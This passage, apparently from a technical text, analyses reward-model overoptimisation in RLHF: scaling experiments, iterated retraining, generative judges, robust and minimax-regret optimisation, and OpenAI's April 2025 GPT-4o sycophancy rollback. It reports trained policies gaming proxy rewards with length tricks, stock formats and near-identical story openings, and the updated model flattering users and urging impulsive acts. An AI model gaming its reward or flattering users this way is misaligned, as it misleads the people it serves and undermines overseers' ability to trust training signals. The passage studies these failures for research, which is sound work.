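DPO fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this avoids overoptimisation, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which penalise errors differently. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

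Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

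The cause must be somewhat different, since there is no reward model to give bad responses high scores. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and one rater prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. DPO's loss depends only on how training changes the odds of A against B. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, a policy that gives each 50% fits the data as well as possible, but so does one that gives A and B 0.1% each and C 99.8%, although nobody judged C. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved a lot of probability to sequences outside the data.

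Longer responses, a familiar way of exploiting preference data, don't fully explain why performance rises and then falls as KL increases. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed which KL levels did best, but performance still rose and then fell.

### Retraining the reward model

Collecting new comparisons on the trained policy's own responses should correct some of the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and adding up k of them gives

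d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k to the gold score. A second round adds 0.69 βd, a third 0.41 βd and a fourth 0.29 βd, so each round adds less than the one before. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances can be summed.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies that mostly had 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions.

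After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every method.

Starting each round from the latest policy worked much worse. Its responses had become less varied, and better feedback could no longer correct the policy. The average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. This also makes the formula less useful, because it assumes that each round continues from the last, while the most reliable method in the experiment started over each time. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was little better than using only the latest one.

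### Larger scale and newer kinds of reward model

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Recent experiments mostly agree, although not every run shows a fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

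This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. If true utilities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of those 2M. If p is 1 and KL is not the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

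In the main test, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. In some runs with noisy labels, log M did slightly better than √(log M). The theory explains why gains level off but not why they fall, because its proof assumes an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true utility given the data. A policy that maximises such a proxy never does worse by optimising harder. Gains can fall only when the proxy is not ideal, as is the case with trained networks.

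Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that give their verdicts as text. They compared judges that answer immediately with judges that reason first, using both to train story-writing policies with online DPO. A separate gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the stories, and they converted its verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings.

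The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered immediately did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judge that answered immediately produced the policy with the highest peak rating. Ratings also fell further after their peak for policies trained with reasoning judges, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run, the rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the 542 that the policy reached with a judge that had no special training. Stopping a judge's training early sometimes improved the policy. A judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

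In the same study, weaker KL penalties mostly gave higher gold ratings, and the weakest one tested did best, so those runs may have ended before the peak. When a reasoning judge supplied the rewards, larger policies peaked earlier, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they measured training progress by KL instead of steps.

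*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Policies trained with ordinary judges showed the usual rise and fall, while those trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores. The difference probably comes from how the judges learned. In this study, a reasoning judge worked well only if it learned from the gold judge's reasoning and not just its final verdicts. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned only from verdicts, because their gold judge gave no reasons.

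Research on rubrics suggests why a proxy's overall accuracy is a poor guide. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy's accuracy on the best responses matters most, because training moves the policy towards them. *CARE* (2026) adds that the set of best responses changes during training, so a rubric refined beforehand can become less accurate at scoring them.

### When the gold model is wrong

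The main criticism of these experiments is that a gold model is also a proxy. It may share errors with the reward model it is supposed to check, in which case a policy can exploit those errors while both scores rise, and the experiment understates the harm. The gold model may also have errors of its own, so its score could fall because it underrates unusual responses that people would like.

The proxy and the gold model make the same error on the riddle by ranking the wrong answer first. The gold model gives the pothole a score of 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, 0.48, so the experiment counts the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

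Shared errors are a serious concern for Gao and colleagues' results because the gold model, the proxies and the policies all came from one family. The labels were also free of noise and came from a single source, so there was no disagreement between raters. The curves are good evidence of how a learned copy of a reward function fails under optimisation, but they do not give a safe KL limit for training on human feedback, where true utility could well peak earlier. The researchers add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

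Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the final summaries, so their check does not have this weakness. It is the best evidence that the fall is not just an artefact of gold models, although it covers only one task and people can also be wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues trained on human labels but used GPT-4 to judge the results, so the fall in win rates might partly reflect differences between human and GPT-4 judgments. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Stiennon and colleagues also found a decline when human labellers judged summaries of Reddit posts.

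In the experiment on repeated rounds, the same gold model labelled the new comparisons and gave the final scores. The proxy therefore got better at imitating that model, including any mistakes it made. Wolf and colleagues' result supports retraining as a remedy for too little data, but not for raters who reward the wrong things.

Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk of shared errors by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families. However, they selected among existing responses rather than training a policy, and no people judged the results.

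The findings on generative judges need the most caution. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak opened with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. Raychev and colleagues also had a different, larger model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the stories from training with immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. The gold judge also answered immediately, so it may have shared preferences with those judges.

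### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same problem can affect a company's tests of its own product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had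 been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier and shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

| Check before release | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
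| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI weighed the good test results against the experts' unease and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

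The user trial was poorly suited to catching this error because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly reflect the same kind of quick judgement as the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of flattery in the moment, flattery will score well in both training and the trial. The expert testers instead compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

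The case is weaker evidence for the rise-then-fall curve, because OpenAI changed the reward as well as optimising it, and published no scores from different stages of training. Sycophancy may have grown as training continued, or the new mix of rewards may have favoured it from the start. If the new mix favoured it from the start, stopping earlier would have reduced the problem without removing its cause.

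## Guarding against the worst plausible reward

Shrinkage corrects an estimated reward by assuming a probability distribution for the true one. Robust optimisation requires only a set of plausible reward functions, without probabilities. The decision-maker chooses the option whose lowest reward across that set is highest.

Suppose the bread shop's owner believes demand will fall between 70 and 130 loaves but can't say where. An order of 70 earns £140 at any demand in that range. If demand is 70, an order of 100 earns only £110 and an order of 130 earns £80. The robust order is therefore 70.

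### From one objective to a set of them

The range from 70 to 130 is an ambiguity set, meaning the set of possibilities that the decision has to withstand. In RLHF, the ambiguity set U contains reward functions close to the proxy r̂, and the developer solves

maximise over π: min over r in U of E[ r(x, y) ].

This resembles a game in which the developer chooses a policy and an imaginary adversary then chooses the reward function in U under which that policy does worst. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the ambiguity set contains probability distributions. Wang and colleagues use distributions over reward functions. Since only the mean reward matters for average utility, their set reduces to the mean reward functions within some distance δ of r̂, where δ is the ambiguity budget.

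For a single prompt, the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Number the possible responses from 1 to n, and suppose that the errors in their scores add up to at most δ, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. If the adversary lowers the reward of response i by one unit, the policy's average reward falls by πᵢ, the probability of that response. The adversary therefore does most damage by spending the whole budget on the most probable response, and the worst-case value of the policy is

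Σᵢ πᵢ · r̂ᵢ − δ · maxᵢ πᵢ.

A policy that always gives the same response loses the full δ. One that divides its probability equally between two responses loses half as much, because the adversary can't lower both scores by the full δ. The second term therefore favours spreading probability over several good responses. For some k, an equal split over the k highest-scoring responses is always optimal, and its worst-case value is the sum of their scores minus δ, all divided by k.

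Take the earlier prompt with three responses, A, B and C, whose scores are 1, 2 and 5.

| Budget δ | Worst case, always C | Worst case, B and C equally | Worst case, all three equally | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Always C |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | B and C equally |
| 6 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | All three equally |

This ambiguity set treats an error in C's score as no more likely than an error in A's, although C's score is probably the least reliable of the three. Wang and colleagues also analyse a set that accounts for this by weighting each error by μᵢ, the response's share of the training data. If the weighted errors add up to at most ε, the penalty becomes ε · maxᵢ( πᵢ / μᵢ ), which is large for a policy that often gives responses that are rare in the data. If the shares are the reference policy's probabilities and ε = 0.05, always giving C has a worst-case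 value of 0. The best policy gives B 97.5% of the time and C 2.5%, for a worst-case value of 1.95.

### Why plan for the worst case?

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) derives DRO from a more basic requirement, that forecasts should rarely be too optimistic. A decision-maker uses T past observations to forecast the expected cost of each possible decision. The paper calls it disappointment when the true expected cost exceeds the forecast. If the forecast for a fixed decision is the plain average of past costs, disappointment occurs about half the time, and more data do not make it less frequent.

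They therefore require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rT) as T grows, whatever the true distribution of the data. The parameter r sets how strict this is. Very high forecasts would meet the requirement easily, so the interesting question is how low a forecast can go. The answer is a worst case. If P̂ stands for the observed frequencies, the lowest permissible forecast is the highest expected cost under any distribution P that satisfies

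Σ P̂ · log( P̂ / P ) ≤ r,

where the sum runs over the possible scenarios. Any rule that gives a lower forecast, even for a single decision and a single dataset, breaks the requirement. A second theorem gives the same result for the decision with the lowest forecast, which is where the optimizer's curse does its damage. DRO is in this sense the least conservative way to keep disappointment rare.

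For example, suppose half of a supplier's past deliveries arrived late. With r = 0.05, the robust forecast is that 65% of deliveries will be late.

The proof first shows that the forecast is rarely too low. It can be too low only if the true distribution lies outside the set, which requires unusual data with a probability of roughly e^(−rT). The proof then shows that any other rule giving a lower forecast for some dataset would fail the requirement. If the truth were a distribution near the edge of the set, that forecast would be too low, and similar datasets would occur too often.

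The theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, a finite number d of scenarios, a closed and bounded set of decisions, and a known cost that varies continuously with the decision. RLHF fits these assumptions poorly. Human comparisons do not measure the cost of each scenario, and Wang and colleagues centre their set on a vector of rewards instead of the observed frequencies. For finite samples, the bound on the probability of disappointment is (T + 1)^d · e^(−rT), where T is the number of observations. With three scenarios and r = 0.05, the bound is about 0.2% for 500 observations, but for 100 it exceeds 1 and is useless. If every possible response counted as a scenario, no realistic dataset would be large enough to give a useful bound.

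The result thus supports the principle of worst-case planning, but it does not show that the one-prompt formula is the right version for language models. It also covers only estimation error, not errors from elicitation and aggregation.

### Ensembles of reward models

The simplest ambiguity set for a reward is a handful of trained reward models. Suppose three models score responses A and B as follows.

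| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Response B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

A has the higher mean score, but B has the higher minimum. A third option is to subtract a multiple of the variance between models from the mean. A's scores vary so much that even a multiple of 0.03 puts B first. Taking the minimum separately for each response is slightly more pessimistic than the max-min formula, because the adversary can use a different model for each response.

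Thomas Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and used a larger gold model as the true utility. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 draws, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any over-optimisation. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The mean did over-optimise on the flipped labels. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced its performance.

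In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human judgements instead of a gold model's labels and came to a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when summarising Reddit posts or giving helpful replies was the task, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement.

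Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those like Coste and colleagues', whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single models, but neither stopped reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused a few stock formats. The reward models in the ensemble all made similar errors, so none gave these responses the low score they deserved. In terms of robust optimisation, the true reward was outside the ambiguity set. This is likely whenever the members learn from the same judgements, because an error in eliciting or aggregating those judgements affects them all.

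Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum did worse than the other rules they tried. One difficulty is that comparisons don't fix the zero point of each model's scores. If 10 is added to both of Model 3's scores in the example above, B still scores 4 points higher than A on that model, but the minimum is now 8 for A and 6 for B, so A wins. Adding a constant to one model's scores cannot change the order of the means. To make minimums and medians meaningful, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

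### Lower scores for unfamiliar responses

A developer can also use a single reward model and subtract an estimate of how unreliable each score is. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies this idea to best-of-n. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, so the size of the prediction error serves as a warning. The method selects the response with the highest value of

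r̂(x, y) − λ · (prediction error),

where λ sets the degree of caution. The researchers tested it on three sets of reasoning problems, with the small network trained only on responses to the first.

| Accuracy with 512 draws | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
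| Caution alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Caution helped on all three sets, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response (last row) was almost as good on the first set and better on the other two. The reward model was evidently a poor judge of these tasks, so the experiment shows more about how caution can limit the harm from a bad proxy than about how to get the most from a good one.

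*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) builds the pessimism into training. An adversary chooses the reward function that minimises the sum of its prediction error on the human comparisons and the average reward it gives the policy. The adversary may choose any reward function, but the penalty grows gradually as the function fits the comparisons less well, so the ambiguity set has no sharp boundary.

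Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this game reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus a supervised loss for imitating good responses, such as those that annotators preferred. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that DPO on its own can move probability to responses that nobody judged. The supervised loss counters this by directly raising the probability of the good responses. DPO already contains a KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty's weight only changes how strongly each example affects the policy, whereas the supervised loss can also change the direction of the update.

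Their theorem guarantees that, with enough comparisons, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, but not that it matches a better policy outside the data. The combined loss beat plain DPO when Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Xu, Kang and colleagues later found the opposite in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), using 1-billion-parameter models that summarised Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 34.0% of the time with the combined loss and 38.8% with DPO. The benefit may therefore depend on the model and the task.

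### The KL penalty as a hedge

The KL penalty in standard RLHF is usually presented as a limit on the feasible set. For a suitable β, maximising E[ r̂ ] − β · KL gives the same policy as maximising E[ r̂ ] over all policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy π₀. On this reading, the developer trusts the proxy completely, but only near π₀.

The same penalty is also a form of robust optimisation, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the proxy overrates response y, negative if it underrates it. For any policy π and a single prompt,

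E_π[ r̂ ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = min over Δ of E_π[ r̂ − Δ ], subject to E_π₀[ exp( Δ / β ) ] ≤ 1.

The left side is the usual RLHF objective, and the right side is a worst case over a family of reward errors. The constraint allows large overestimates only for responses that π₀ rarely gives, and only if the proxy underrates others. An overestimate cannot exceed β · log( 1 / π₀(y) ). In the three-response example with β = 1, this limit is 0.5 for A, which π₀ gives 60% of the time, and 4.6 for C.

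The worst error for a given policy is Δ(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ). The policy trained with β = 1 gives A, B and C with probabilities of 27.2%, 48.1% and 24.7%, so the worst errors raise A's reward by 0.79 and lower B's by 0.21 and C's by 3.21. All three responses are then worth 1.79, so no other policy would do better against the same errors. This is also the value of the penalised objective, 2.47 − 0.68.

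*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) had already linked penalties to worst-case rewards in this way. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves the other direction, that planning for a set of possible rewards amounts to adding a penalty on the policy. The term δ · maxᵢ πᵢ in the one-prompt formula is such a penalty.

If the true errors fall outside the family, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result in probability theory, still gives a bound. For any λ > 0,

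E_π[ error ] ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + log E_π₀[ exp( λ · error ) ] ).

Wang and colleagues state the bound for the absolute difference between r̂ and r*, but it also holds for the signed difference r̂ − r*. The first term on the right is the drift from the reference policy, which a developer can estimate. The second depends only on the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses. If those errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the best λ gives a bound of s · √(2 · KL) on the average overestimate. For s = 1, the bound is 4 at a KL of 8 and 8 at a KL of 32.

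For λ = 1/β, one can rearrange the inequality into a lower limit on true utility:

E_π[ r* ] ≥ E_π[ r̂ ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) − β · log E_π₀[ exp( error / β ) ].

The last term does not depend on π, so standard RLHF maximises a guaranteed minimum for true utility. The guarantee can be weak. Suppose C is really worth 0 instead of 5 and the other two scores are right. For β = 1, the guaranteed minimum is then 0.89. The trained policy's true utility is 1.23, which is above this minimum but below the reference policy's 1.38.

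### Is limiting drift enough?

Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge". It reduces the damage by limiting how far the policy can move, but the policy still optimises the same faulty proxy, and they would prefer to correct the reward. They add that some large training runs have dropped the penalty, although the first example they cite used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned score. In their own method, the KL divergence only helps to set the size of δ, which grows as the policy drifts. Eisenstein and colleagues also see the penalty as a complement to better reward models. They note that it doesn't directly address the reward model's errors, especially when the comparisons involve responses from a model other than π₀.

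The duality result weakens part of this criticism, because the penalised objective is mathematically equivalent to optimising a corrected reward. But the correction depends only on β and π₀, so two equally rare responses with equal scores get the same correction, even if annotators have compared one a thousand times and the other never.

The best theoretical defence of the penalty comes from Kwa and colleagues, who show that true utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is consistent with this, since its last term is infinite for errors with a heavy upper tail but finite for light-tailed ones when λ is small enough. But a finite bound on the error does not guarantee an improvement. In the example with C, the error can't exceed 5, so it has no tail, but it is concentrated on a bad response. Independence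 therefore matters as much as light tails, and it is harder to check.

### The charge of over-caution

Protecting against bad outcomes gives up some performance when outcomes are good, and Xu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty gives up too much by ruling out good policies merely because they are far from π₀. They instead make the reward model itself pessimistic. They repeatedly pick the highest-scoring of 64 responses, then train the reward model to lower that response's score relative to the reference policy's, while still fitting the human comparisons. In principle, a policy can then maximise the score without any penalty.

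| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

These are win rates against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, again according to an AI judge. Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not, so a large KL divergence is not always a sign of reward hacking. But the standard recipe, an ordinary reward model with a penalty, scored 40.2%, almost the same as the best result. The experiment shows that good policies exist far from π₀. It does not show that the penalty lost much by excluding them. Xu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of such a loss from a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the judge's score is the true reward by construction. Their method scored 98.3 on this task,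 and the standard recipe scored 91.8.

DRO faces a similar criticism. In experiments by Wang and colleagues with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, DRO raised the gold score by at most 0.79 above its starting level, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, both without protection. Ensembles also did worse than unprotected training, at 0.94 with the mean and 1.00 with a penalty for disagreement. The apparent contradiction with Coste and colleagues comes from a difference in what the two teams measured. Coste and colleagues mainly compared scores at the end of optimisation, where preventing a late decline makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues compared the highest score each method reached, which assumes that the developer knows when to stop.

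The one-prompt formula suggests why DRO gives up so much. Its penalty depends on the largest probability in the policy but not on which response has it. With δ = 6 in the earlier example, the robust policy gives A, B and C equal probability, so it doesn't use the scores even if they rank the responses correctly.

Defenders of pessimism can reply that the problem is applying it too broadly. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes this argument against methods that keep the whole distribution of responses close to the original, because such methods penalise all unusual responses, including good ones. Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each score still allows an unusual response whose score is reliable. The developer can also choose a smaller δ, but that requires some evidence about how wrong the proxy is.

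Neither reply changes what counts as a bad outcome. The shop that orders 70 loaves earns £140 at every demand in the range, so the worst-case calculation ignores the £120 it misses if demand is 130, when it could have earned £260. To take missed gains into account, the owner would have to minimise worst-case regret instead.

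## Minimising worst-case regret instead

The bread shop's owner can also judge each order by how far it might fall short of the best one. Every loaf too many wastes £1 and every loaf too few loses £2 of profit.

| Order | Profit if demand is 70 | Profit if demand is 130 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | £140 | £140 | £120 |
| 110 | £100 | £220 | £40 |
| 130 | £80 | £260 | £60 |

An order of 110 has the smallest worst-case regret. It guarantees a profit of only £100, compared with £140 for an order of 70, but its profit is never more than £40 below that of the best order.

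### Savage's alternative to the worst case

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this criterion, minimax regret, in 1951. Abraham Wald had earlier suggested choosing the option with the best worst case. Savage called Wald's rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it can make any amount of evidence irrelevant. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the econometrician Charles Manski gives the example of a planner who knows the success rate of an old treatment and runs a trial of a new one.

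Suppose the old treatment cures half of all patients, and the planner decides in advance how to act on each possible trial result. Any plan that might adopt the new treatment could, through a lucky trial, adopt it when it cures fewer than half. The worst case for such a plan is worse than never adopting the new treatment, so Wald's rule keeps the old treatment even if the new one cures every patient in the trial. Minimax regret comes close to adopting whichever treatment has the higher observed success rate. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes a minimax-regret choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal".

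Worst-case planning can also give too much weight to a scenario in which every option does badly, as Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. Suppose one plan for electricity supply costs 100 in a disaster and 50 otherwise, while a second costs 101 in a disaster and 10 otherwise. The worst-case rule selects the first plan because it saves 1 in a disaster, although it costs 40 more otherwise. Minimax regret selects the second, whose regret never exceeds 1.

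Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with the worst-case rule and 0.329 with minimax regret. Minimising average cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would have given 0.325.

If the probabilities of the scenarios were known, the option with the lowest average regret would also have the best average result, because the best achievable result in each scenario doesn't depend on the planner's choice. The two criteria can lead to different choices only when the planner judges options by their worst case.

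### The regret of a policy

Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret to RLHF. Let V_r(π) be the average reward of policy π under reward function r, and let U again be the ambiguity set around the proxy. Distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO) solves

minimise over π: max over r in U of [ max over π′ of V_r(π′) − V_r(π) ].

The developer first commits to a policy π. The adversary then picks a plausible reward function, and π′ is the policy the developer would have chosen if it had known that function. DRRO minimises the most reward the developer could lose by choosing π instead of π′, whereas DRO maximises the worst-case reward of π itself.

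Problems of this kind are usually hard to solve. Wang and colleagues note that even classical versions are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. More recent formulations, including the one in Fiechtner and Blanchet's *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025), often need elaborate optimisation methods. RLHF is easier because two simplifications apply.

The first, as in DRO, is that only mean rewards matter. The ambiguity set limits the Wasserstein distance from the proxy, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If rewards move by at most δ on average, their mean also moves by at most δ. Conversely, shifting the proxy itself can produce any mean within δ. The adversary therefore only has to choose one mean reward for each response, subject to

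Σᵢ | rᵢ − r̂ᵢ | ≤ δ

for every prompt.

The adversary has a separate budget for each prompt. If the developer can also choose the response probabilities for each prompt independently, the problem splits into a separate one for each prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can only approximate the separate solutions.

For a single prompt, the adversary does the most damage by raising the reward of one response i by the full δ. Always giving that response would then earn r̂ᵢ + δ. The policy earns its average proxy reward plus δπᵢ, because it gives response i only some of the time. The worst-case regret is therefore

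max over i of [ r̂ᵢ + δ − Σⱼ πⱼ r̂ⱼ − δπᵢ ].

The adversary in DRO lowers the reward of the policy's most frequent response, whereas the adversary in DRRO raises the reward of a good response that the policy gives too rarely.

### An example with three responses

Suppose responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 0.5. The greedy policy always gives A, the response with the highest proxy reward.

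| Policy | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DRO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| DRRO | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Against the DRRO policy, the adversary might raise B's reward from 0.8 to 1.3. Always giving B would then earn 1.3, while the policy earns 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 1.09, so its regret is 0.21. Raising A's reward to 1.5 instead also produces a regret of 0.21. Giving either one more often would increase the regret from raising the other's reward.

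DRO has a higher worst-case regret than the greedy policy. If A is really worth 1.5, DRO's equal split earns 1.15 on average, 0.35 less than always giving A. The split protects against a low reward, but it gives up reward if the top response is even better than the proxy suggests.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy always has a simple form. There is a threshold t such that every response except the top one gets probability

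πᵢ = max( r̂ᵢ − t, 0 ) / δ,

and the top response gets the rest. They call this water-filling, after the way water settles at one level in a vessel with an uneven floor. In the example t is 0.65, so B gets (0.8 − 0.65) / 0.5 = 0.3, and C, which scores below the threshold, gets nothing.

We find the threshold t by starting at the top score and lowering it in small steps. Each step of size ε reduces the adversary's best attack by ε, but moves ε/δ of probability from the top response to each other response above the threshold. This lowers the expected score by ε/δ times the sum of those responses' gaps from the top score. Lowering t is worthwhile as long as the gaps add up to less than δ, and must stop when all the probability is in use. B's gap is 0.2, so here t falls until the probability runs out.

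| Budget δ | DRRO: A, B, C | DRO: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.25 | 90%, 10%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 70%, 30%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 10 | 37%, 35%, 29% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Both methods become greedy as δ goes to zero and approach an equal split over all responses as δ grows. DRRO changes gradually and keeps using the scores, while DRO jumps from one equal split to the next.

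The limit for large δ would be useless for a language model, because almost all strings of text are gibberish. The formula doesn't account for how unlikely a random string is to be worth δ more than its score. The budget δ must therefore stay small compared with the difference in score between sensible and senseless responses.

### If the proxy's ranking is right

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the proxy never ranks two responses in the wrong order, even if its scores are wrong in size, the DRRO policy has at least as much true utility as the DRO policy with the same budget. They do this by showing that DRRO gives the best response, the best two, the best three and so on at least as much total probability as DRO does. In the example, DRRO gives A 70% while DRO gives it 50%, and both give A and B together 100%.

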